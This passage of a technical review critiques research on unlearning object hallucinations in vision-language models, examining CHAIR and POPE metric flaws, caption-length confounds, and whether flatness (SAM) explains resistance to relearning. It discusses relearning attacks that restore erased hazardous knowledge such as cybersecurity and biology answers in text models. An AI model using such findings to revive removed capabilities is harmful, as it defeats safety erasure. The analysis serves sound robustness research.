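Another problem is that Fang and colleagues probably copied EFUF's starting human-checked rates from Xing and colleagues. Those rates are identical in the two papers, and so are the informativeness scores, for which a language model judges how much of the picture's main content a caption covers. Xing and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and Fang and colleagues used DeepSeek, and two judges are unlikely to agree to the decimal on both models, before and after unlearning. The CHAIR-S scores differ, so the captions were probably not the same. If Fang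 and colleagues copied the human-checked rates, EFUF's 24% and 29% on LLaVA come from separate audits, perhaps with different reviewers and photographs, and the rise may not reflect relearning at all.

### The exhaustive prompt

When asked to list every object, LLaVA with EFUF had a CHAIR-S of 50.5%, slightly above the untreated model's 49.4% on the ordinary prompt. The untreated model would probably hallucinate more under the exhaustive prompt too, since small changes in wording can have large effects on CHAIR-S. Fang and colleagues do not report its score on that prompt, so EFUF may have kept some of its benefit.

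When the prompt asked for more objects, SARE's CHAIR-S was 39.9% on LLaVA and 37.5% on mPLUG-Owl, compared with 37.3% on mPLUG-Owl with the ordinary prompt. The mPLUG-Owl model may have mostly ignored the request. Its BLEU-1 score, which measures word overlap with short human captions, rose from 53.5 to 57.2, whereas a long list of objects would normally lower it.

Fang and colleagues conclude that SARE makes the model rely more on visual evidence, but the POPE scores are evidence against this. Under the exhaustive prompt, LLaVA's F1 score fell from 85.9 to 68.5 with EFUF and from 86.7 to 67.7 with SARE. mPLUG-Owl's scores fell to 74.0 with EFUF and 71.6 with SARE. LLaVA's lower scores are close to the 66.7 that a model would get by always answering "yes", so the prompt may have made it answer "yes" more often. Fang and colleagues do not explain how they combined a request for a long description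 with yes-or-no questions, and the cause of the drop remains unclear without separate figures for precision and recall.

### Missing controls and details

The relearning samples come from the data that produced the hallucinations, so the results don't show which errors were revived and which were newly taught. Fang and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on accurate captions from a new field, and they did not run a split test or a quantization test.

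The tests also covered the untreated model only in its original state, so part of the rise in the unlearned models could be an ordinary effect of the fine-tuning data. One extra run, with the untreated model fine-tuned on the same data, would have shown whether it was.

The paper doesn't give the learning rate, batch size or number of passes for relearning, or say which layers either kind of fine-tuning changed. Fang and colleagues also don't report repeated runs with different random seeds. That omission is serious because SARE's two results for its default setting differ by an unexplained 5.3 points, which is more than SARE's rise after LoRA training on LLaVA.

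Both models date from 2023. On newer models, unlearning has fewer hallucinations to remove, so a rebound is harder to measure. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, for example, Obliviate reduced hallucination by 1.4 points. With 1,600 captions, a change that small could be due to chance, so a rebound calculated from it would mean little.

### Errors in CHAIR's counting

CHAIR covers only the 80 kinds of object annotated in MSCOCO. LLaVA's description of a picture of a plane included a nonexistent "landing gear", which is not one of those 80. Unlearning could remove that error, or later fine-tuning could restore it, without changing the CHAIR score.

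CHAIR also matches words without considering their context. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a caption calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy a sunny afternoon. CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination, although the caption doesn't claim that anyone is there. A caption that quotes the word "cat" from someone's shirt can also count as an error. But if a caption describes two people and the photograph shows one, CHAIR records no error. Chen and colleagues dropped the word "orange" from their analyses because of such mislabelling.

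Mistakes in the annotations add to the problem. Neuhaus and Hein found photographs in which the original annotators had missed a person behind glass or a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. A caption that correctly mentioned either would count as hallucinated.

CHAIR and human reviewers can therefore disagree widely. For LLaVA with EFUF, people found hallucinations in far fewer captions than CHAIR did. For untreated MiniGPT-4, people found more errors than CHAIR did in the tests by Xing and colleagues. One would expect the MiniGPT-4 result, because people can object to anything in a caption, while CHAIR checks only 80 kinds of object.

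### Shorter captions and missing objects

A model can improve its CHAIR score by writing shorter captions. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) had an untreated LLaVA-1.5-7B caption the same 400 photographs under different length limits.

| Token limit | Average words | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 | 28.0% | 10.7% |
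| 80 | 60.8 | 36.5% | 13.8% |
| 128 | 84.2 | 51.3% | 17.9% |

Lowering the token limit from 128 to 80 cut CHAIR-S by 14.8 points without any training, while SARE cut it by 15.0 points on LLaVA. If SARE shortened the captions by about a quarter, that alone could explain its reduction in CHAIR-S. Shorter captions would be less likely to explain the reduction in CHAIR-I, which fell by 7.4 points with SARE and by 4.1 with the lower token limit.

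Fang and colleagues do not report caption length, but their BLEU-1 scores suggest that it changed. MSCOCO's human captions are short, so extra detail in a model's caption tends to lower the word overlap that BLEU-1 measures. SARE raised mPLUG-Owl's BLEU-1 score from 43.3 to 53.5. Removing one or two imaginary objects from a 90-word caption would add only a point or two, so the captions must also have changed in other ways.

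BLEU-1 also moved back toward its value before unlearning as hallucinations returned. With EFUF on mPLUG-Owl, it fell from 52.3 to 45.8 after 140 relearning samples. The correlation between CHAIR-S and BLEU-1 is −0.98 across the eleven mPLUG-Owl results with the ordinary prompt, and −0.90 on LLaVA. Part of the apparent relapse may therefore be captions growing longer again.

One of Fang and colleagues' examples fits this explanation. In it, the models must describe a train station in at least 100 words. EFUF's caption grows from about 60 words before relearning to about 90 afterwards, adding some people and a handbag. SARE's caption stays at about 55 words and mentions only the station and its two trains. It avoids new errors but remains well short of the required length.

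Fine-tuning data alone can change caption length. Sandhu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on selected attention heads, using pairs that favoured MSCOCO's short captions over the model's own, and the average caption shrank from 61 words to 28. LoRA training on long descriptions could lengthen captions and so raise CHAIR-S without reviving any particular false association.

A word count does not always reveal that a model is naming fewer objects. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) studied four preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. One version, RLAIF-V, wrote slightly longer captions than the untreated model (93 words against 90) but named 2.2 kinds of object per caption instead of 3.2. In all four models, recall (the share of the objects present that a caption mentions) fell along with the hallucination rate.

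Lee then asked how much of each improvement the untreated model could match by stopping earlier. Adding a constant to the score of the end-of-text token makes the model finish sooner. Lee increased the constant until the untreated model's recall was equal to the trained model's, and compared their CHAIR-I scores:

stopping share = 1 − (gain that remains at equal recall) / (original gain)

For CHAIR-DPO, preference training lowered CHAIR-I from 14.4% to 3.9%, a gain of 10.5 points. At equal recall, the untreated model scored 6.3%, which reduced the gain to 2.4 points and put the stopping share at 77%. For three of the four models, the share was between 58% and 86% on two separate sets of 500 photographs. The fourth had no measurable gain left at equal recall.

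These results show that, even on the same base model, CHAIR alone cannot rule out that EFUF or SARE works by leaving objects out. They do not prove that either method does so, because these models are preference-trained. The informativeness score is a weak substitute for recall. It fell only from 90.9 to 88.5 in the run by Xing and colleagues that damaged ShareGPT4V's ability to write long sentences.

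Repetition also affects CHAIR-I, because it counts every mention of an object. In Lee's tests on MSCOCO photographs, 57% to 65% of object mentions repeated a kind of object the caption had already named. Counting each kind once per caption raised the untreated model's hallucination rate from 14.4% to 26.4%. A model could therefore improve its CHAIR-I score by mentioning the real laptop three times, even if the imaginary mouse stayed in the caption.

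Reporting the missing figures takes little extra work. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports caption length, precision, recall and F1 alongside CHAIR. The annotations CHAIR already uses are enough to calculate recall for EFUF and SARE before and after each update.

### Label errors and "yes" bias in POPE

POPE avoids the caption-length problem because each question covers one object. But its scores hardly changed when CHAIR-S showed hallucinations returning. With EFUF on LLaVA, POPE stayed between 84.0 and 86.1 through all the relearning and LoRA tests. With SARE on mPLUG-Owl, it rose from 82.3 to 84.0 after 140 samples even though CHAIR-S got worse.

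Its labels also contain many mistakes. When Neuhaus and Hein checked them, 9.3% of the objects labelled as present were absent and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Among the objects labelled as absent, 1.7% were present and 4.3% were ambiguous. In one case, a separate mouse and keyboard were labelled as a laptop, so a model that correctly says there is no laptop is marked wrong.

These mistakes can reorder models with similar scores. On the original labels, only 4.4 points of average F1 separated the first of 17 models from the last. InternVL2.5-26B ranked first on those labels but tenth on the corrected ones. SARE's lead over EFUF on LLaVA was 0.8 points, which is too small to show better object recognition.

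POPE scores also depend on how readily a model answers "yes". Lee shifted the untreated model's threshold between "yes" and "no", without changing its weights, until it answered "yes" as often as each preference-trained model. Its accuracy then came within 0.8 points of each trained model's. A report should therefore give the share of "yes" answers beside the POPE score. Fang and colleagues do not report this share.

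Many newer models now answer over 90% of POPE's questions correctly for both present and absent objects, which leaves little room to measure further progress. The black-out test by Li, Zhou and colleagues is harder. Half of the answers should be "yes", but LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" 73% of the time. Qwen2-VL-2B correctly answered "no" for 94.2% of the covered objects, while the much larger Qwen2-VL-72B did so for only 64.2%.

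## Whether flatness explains the stability

CHAIR-S rose less with SARE than with EFUF in every fine-tuning test. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the forget loss. They think EFUF leaves the weights in a sharp minimum, where a slight change brings hallucinations back, while SARE leads them to a flat region, where hallucinations stay unlikely after such a change. But SARE could resist relearning for another reason, and then choosing the flattest model might not give developers the most durable erasure.

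### Loss surfaces of text models

The most direct evidence for flatness comes from text-only models. Fan and colleagues plotted the ordinary training loss on the forget set around the unlearned weights θ:

height at (x, y) = loss(θ + x·r₁ + y·r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are two random directions, and a greater height means more complete forgetting. Around a model unlearned with NPO alone, the surface changes sharply near the centre. With SAM or any of the four other smoothing techniques, it is much flatter. On the data to be kept, the surfaces look much the same with and without smoothing, so the difference is specific to the erased material.

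Durability also tended to improve with more smoothing. RMU's surface became slightly smoother when SAM perturbed only the three layers that RMU trains. Perturbing the first seven layers smoothed it further and increased resistance to relearning. But the gain was small. After three passes over 20 samples, unlearning effectiveness fell from 0.66 to 0.41 with SAM and to 0.36 without it.

The radius had a similar effect in the Harry Potter experiment. After relearning, word-for-word recall was 67.5 without SAM, 70.9 with a radius of 0.001, 58.4 with 0.01 and 53.0 with 0.1. A larger radius should produce a larger flat region, so these results fit the explanation. But the largest radius also damaged knowledge the model should have kept, which may account for some of the lower recall.

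The plots are weaker evidence than they look, because random directions nearly always miss the most damaging one, and a surface that looks flat in the plot can still be steep in that direction. The plots also do not separate durable models from fragile ones. All five smoothed versions of NPO look flatter than the plain one, but random smoothing gave far less protection than SAM after three passes over 20 samples.

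### Paths between unlearned models

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, look at flatness on a larger scale. Mode connectivity means that a path through weight space joins two separately trained models without the loss getting worse along the way. For unlearning, the path must keep the training loss low on retained data and high on forgotten data. Cheng and Amiri try straight lines and also curves of the form

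φ(t) = (1 − t)²·θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)·θ₁₂ + t²·θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two unlearned models, t runs from 0 to 1, and training chooses the weights θ₁₂ that bend the curve. They test the model at 16 evenly spaced points.

Two runs of NPO with different random seeds, unlearning news articles and books, produced models joined by a smooth path. Forgetting and useful knowledge each stayed at similar levels along that path. Good solutions therefore seem to be connected rather than isolated, as one would expect if broad regions of successful erasure exist.

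But these models came from ordinary NPO, without SAM, and in tests by Fan and colleagues ordinary NPO lost most of its forgetting after 40 samples. A smooth path is evidently not enough to make forgetting last. The loss could also change steeply away from the path, which is only a line through a space with billions of dimensions.

Models along a smooth path can also differ in ways the main scores miss. For RMU on news articles, forgetting and retained knowledge barely changed along the path, while a measure of privacy leakage ranged from −100 to +100. A path can also be smooth when unlearning is poor. Cheng and Amiri measure the barrier on each path, which compares its worst point with the worse of its two ends. The barrier fell from 18.1 for a one-billion-parameter model forgetting 1% of its data to 0.0 for an eight-billion-parameter model forgetting 10%, but unlearning quality fell too.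 They also report that combining models along a path can improve resistance to relearning. That supports the idea of broad regions more directly, though combining models might help for other reasons.

### SARE's missing measurement

Fang and colleagues do not measure sharpness, because they say computing it exactly would take too much computation for a model with seven billion parameters. They use the rebounds after relearning and LoRA training as a substitute, which makes the argument circular, because flatness is supposed to explain those rebounds. They also cite a figure as evidence that a slight weight change makes hallucinations spike, but the figure shows hallucination rates after fine-tuning on different numbers of samples. Without knowing how far the weights moved, readers cannot tell whether the change was slight.

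An exact calculation would indeed be impractical, since it would have to search every direction. A rough estimate would cost almost nothing:

estimated sharpness = ℓ_f(θ + δ*) − ℓ_f(θ)

SARE already computes the loss at both of these points in every training step, as part of calculating the gradient, so the program would only have to save the two numbers. The estimate could miss the worst direction, but it would allow a comparison between EFUF and SARE on the same clauses.

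### A slope that grows as forgetting proceeds

The form of SARE's forget loss raises another difficulty. The argument here is an inference from the formula, not a published finding. Let z be the score the model gives to the word "mouse", and let S be the sum of e raised to the score of every other token. Then

p = eᶻ / (eᶻ + S)

log p = z − log(eᶻ + S)

The slope of log p with respect to z is therefore 1 − p, and the second derivative is −p(1 − p). As "mouse" becomes less likely, the slope approaches 1 and the curvature approaches zero. The loss therefore keeps falling almost linearly as z decreases and never reaches a minimum, flat or sharp.

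Training can still settle, because the retain losses push back. It does so where the forces balance:

λ1·∇L_neg = −(∇L_pos + λ2·∇L_sent)

At such a point the forget loss could usually still be lowered, but the retain losses keep the model from moving further. "Sharp minimum" is therefore a poor description of where EFUF ends up, at least for the forget loss.

SAM could still make this slope gentler with respect to the weights by reducing the mapping layers' influence on the score for "mouse". Fang and colleagues do not measure whether it does.

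NPO behaves differently. If π is the probability of the whole unwanted text and π₀ its probability under the original model, NPO multiplies gradient ascent's slope by

w = 2(π/π₀)^β / (1 + (π/π₀)^β)

The table applies this to a clause of 20 tokens that each start with a probability of 0.5, using β = 0.1, the value Fan and colleagues chose for books and news.

| Probability of each token | Slope with gradient ascent | Slope with NPO |
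|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.019 |
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.0002 |

NPO's forget loss therefore becomes flat by itself as forgetting proceeds. Yet this does not protect the model, since plain NPO relapses quickly. Someone who fine-tunes the model on the erased text normally uses the ordinary training loss, whose slope still has size 1 − p. Flatness in the forget loss is useful only if the loss used for relearning is flat as well. (The plots by Fan and colleagues avoid this problem because they show the ordinary training loss.)

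The same formulas suggest a simpler explanation for SARE's results, which is that it lowers the false word's probability further. Suppose later fine-tuning raises the score for "mouse" by 2. A probability of 0.10 would rise to 0.45, but a probability of 0.01 would rise to only 0.07. A model that starts with a lower probability can therefore take more fine-tuning before the error returns, even on a steep slope. SARE hallucinated less than EFUF before any relearning, so it may have had this advantage, but Fang and colleagues do not report the probabilities.

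### A radius about as long as one training step

SARE's perturbation radius of 0.05 is also very small compared with the weight changes in ordinary fine-tuning. A full AdamW step at a learning rate of 0.00001 moves the mapping layers of LLaVA-v1.5-7B by about 0.046, so the first step of later fine-tuning could cover most of that radius, however small the gradients are.

Fang and colleagues do not give the settings for relearning, so the distances below are rough estimates. With a batch size of 16 and the same learning rate, one pass over 140 samples takes nine steps. These steps would move the mapping layers by about 0.14 if their directions were unrelated, and by about 0.41 if they all pointed the same way. For 10,000 samples, the range would be about 1.1 to 29. Even the shortest distance is nearly three times the radius.

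The mismatch may be larger in the text-only experiments. Fan and colleagues used a radius of 0.01 on models with about seven billion weights. If the relearner trained all the weights using an Adam-type optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00001, the first step alone would be about 0.84 long, or 84 times the radius. SAM still slowed relearning in these experiments, so protection inside the radius cannot be the whole explanation.

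One possible reply is that the flat region extends well beyond the radius. Training repeats the perturbation at every step, from new weights and with new false clauses, which may reduce the model's sensitivity over an area much wider than a single neighbourhood. The flat region cannot reach the original weights, however, because the model hallucinates at its full rate there. If SARE's one pass over about 30,000 samples also used a batch size of 16, the same arithmetic puts the original weights between 2 and 86 away. That leaves plenty of room for the flat region to extend beyond 0.05, but nobody appears to have measured how far it reaches.

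Another reply is that few of these steps would point in the most damaging direction. That may well be true, but it would help EFUF too, so it cannot by itself explain why SARE's unlearning lasts longer.

### Changes that relearning easily reverses

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* explains fragility through the model's activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, it applies principal component analysis to the activations on the forget set. This finds the directions in which the activations vary most (the dominant components) and those in which they vary little (the minor ones). If h_o, h_u and h_r are the activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning, the recovery along component v is

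recovery = (h_u − h_r)·v / (h_u − h_o)·v

The value is 1 if relearning fully reversed the change and 0 if it reversed none of it. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change in minor components. The same pattern reportedly holds for models trained with SAM, whose changes also lie mainly along dominant components.

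A simplified theory behind the method predicts that

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

where σ² is the variance along the component, T the number of relearning steps and c a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second.

The MCU method provides some causal evidence as well. It removes the top components from the activations before computing the forget loss, which directs unlearning towards the minor ones. In the controls, the same number of middle or random components were removed instead. Accuracy on cybersecurity questions after relearning was 31.6% with the top components removed, 36.9% with the middle ones and 37.6% with random ones. On biology questions, it was 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%. The choice of components therefore matters, though the differences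 are moderate.

The effect also depends on what MCU is combined with. These tests included CIR, which filters shared components out of each update. Without CIR, adding MCU to RMU reduced the rise in cybersecurity accuracy only from 26.0 to 25.1 points.

This explanation may overlap with the one based on flatness. In a linear layer trained with squared error, the loss curves most along the directions in which the inputs are largest. Relearning would then quickly reverse changes to dominant components, where the loss curves sharply, while changes to minor components would last because the loss is flat there. The practical advice still differs, since MCU chooses where to make the change and SAM tries to flatten the loss around it.

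One could run the same analysis for hallucinations on the output of the mapping layers. If correct captions of laptops and mice share their dominant components with false mentions of these objects, ordinary fine-tuning could reverse the erasure even if its data contained no false captions.

### Plateaus and uneven curvature

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, ask what makes harmful fine-tuning slow. Earlier work had focused on the condition number, κ, which is the largest curvature of the loss divided by the smallest. When κ is large, a step short enough to be safe in the steepest direction makes little progress in the flattest one. For gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, a classical result limits the squared distance from the optimum after t steps to at most

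(1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × the squared distance at the start

After 100 steps, this limit is below 0.01% of its starting value with κ = 10, but still about 90% with κ = 1,000. It is only an upper limit, however, so fine-tuning can be much faster. Nguyen and colleagues also derive lower limits, which depend on the size of the gradients during fine-tuning. They conclude that slow relearning requires both a large κ and a plateau, a region where the gradient of the harmful training loss is small.

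The plateau part is nearly the same as SAM. A step of length ρ lowers the harmful loss by about ρ times the length of its gradient. Nguyen and colleagues train the model to make this drop small. When the unlearning method is gradient ascent, the harmful loss is the forget loss with its sign reversed, so the drop equals the rise that SAM penalises.

Fan and colleagues aim for low curvature, while Nguyen and colleagues deliberately raise the largest curvature and lower the smallest. They report that their method, BECON, also improves resistance to relearning in unlearned language models. If a model with some very sharp directions can resist relearning, a uniformly flat region is not necessary. However, the theory behind BECON assumes plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, and AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight, which may reduce the effect of uneven curvature.

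### Whether the model leaves its original minimum

In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026), Chang and Khanna study an earlier stage, when unlearning begins to push a model away from its original weights. They treat the loss near those weights as a bowl and ask whether each update moves the model further out or lets it slide back. With a single weight and no randomness, each step multiplies the distance by

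1 − η(1 − α)·h_r + η·α·h_f

where η is the learning rate, α the weight on forgetting, and h_r and h_f the curvatures of the loss on retained and forgotten data. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.5, curvatures of 2 and 4 give a factor of 1.1, and the model moves away. If the curvatures are swapped, the factor is 0.9 and the model returns.

With many weights and random batches, the result also depends on coherence, which measures how closely the curvature directions of different examples align. When retained and forgotten examples align closely, their updates largely cancel. Chang and Khanna find that examples memorised through their individual noise are easier to unlearn than examples with strong shared features. Their detailed analysis covers a two-layer image network and assumes that every example's gradient is zero at the start.

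False mentions of objects are probably difficult to unlearn, because "mouse" depends on features that many correct captions share. If unlearning barely moves the model out of its original minimum, later fine-tuning would need only a small change to return it there. This is an extrapolation, because the theory concerns whether erasure can begin and does not directly address relearning.

### Sharpness depends on how weights are scaled

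A well-known objection to any explanation based on sharpness is that two sets of weights can compute the same function and still have different sharpness. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a and then by b. The pairs a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same output for every input, but the gradient with respect to the two weights is about seven times as long for the second pair. LoRA has the same property, since multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves their product unchanged.

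Sharpness values therefore mean little when compared across models, and a radius of 0.05 may be large for one model and tiny for another. This objection is weaker when comparing EFUF with SARE, which start from the same weights and change only the same layers. Fang and colleagues cite ASAM, a version of SAM designed to be unaffected by rescaling the weights, but SARE uses SAM's ordinary perturbation.

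### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A useful experiment would train several versions of LLaVA-v1.5-7B on EFUF's data, with and without the worst-case perturbation, and with and without removal of the dominant components. Every run would stop at the same average probability for the false clauses, so that no version had the advantage of having forgotten more. The researchers would then take the following measurements before fine-tuning all the models in the same way.

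| Explanation | Measurement before fine-tuning | Expected in durable models |
|---|---|---|
| Flat region | Largest rise in forget loss that a search of many steps finds, at several radii | A small rise |
| Minor components | Share of the activation change outside the dominant components | A large share |
| Plateau with uneven curvature | Gradient length and condition number | A short gradient and a large condition number |

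The text-only results suggest that the stability may have more than one explanation. SAM and MCU each reduced the return of cybersecurity knowledge when added to the same base method. Determining whether they work in the same way would require measuring sharpness and activation changes in the same models.

A test that takes less compute would need only one EFUF model and one SARE model. Researchers could fine-tune the EFUF model and add the resulting weight change to the SARE model in small steps, measuring the forget loss after each one. They would also fine-tune the SARE model and add its weight change to the EFUF model in the same way. If the SARE model lies in a flat region that extends this far, its forget loss should rise slowly even under the change that revived EFUF's hallucinations. If the loss rises as steeply as EFUF's did, SARE's durability must depend more on where its own fine-tuning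 moves the weights.
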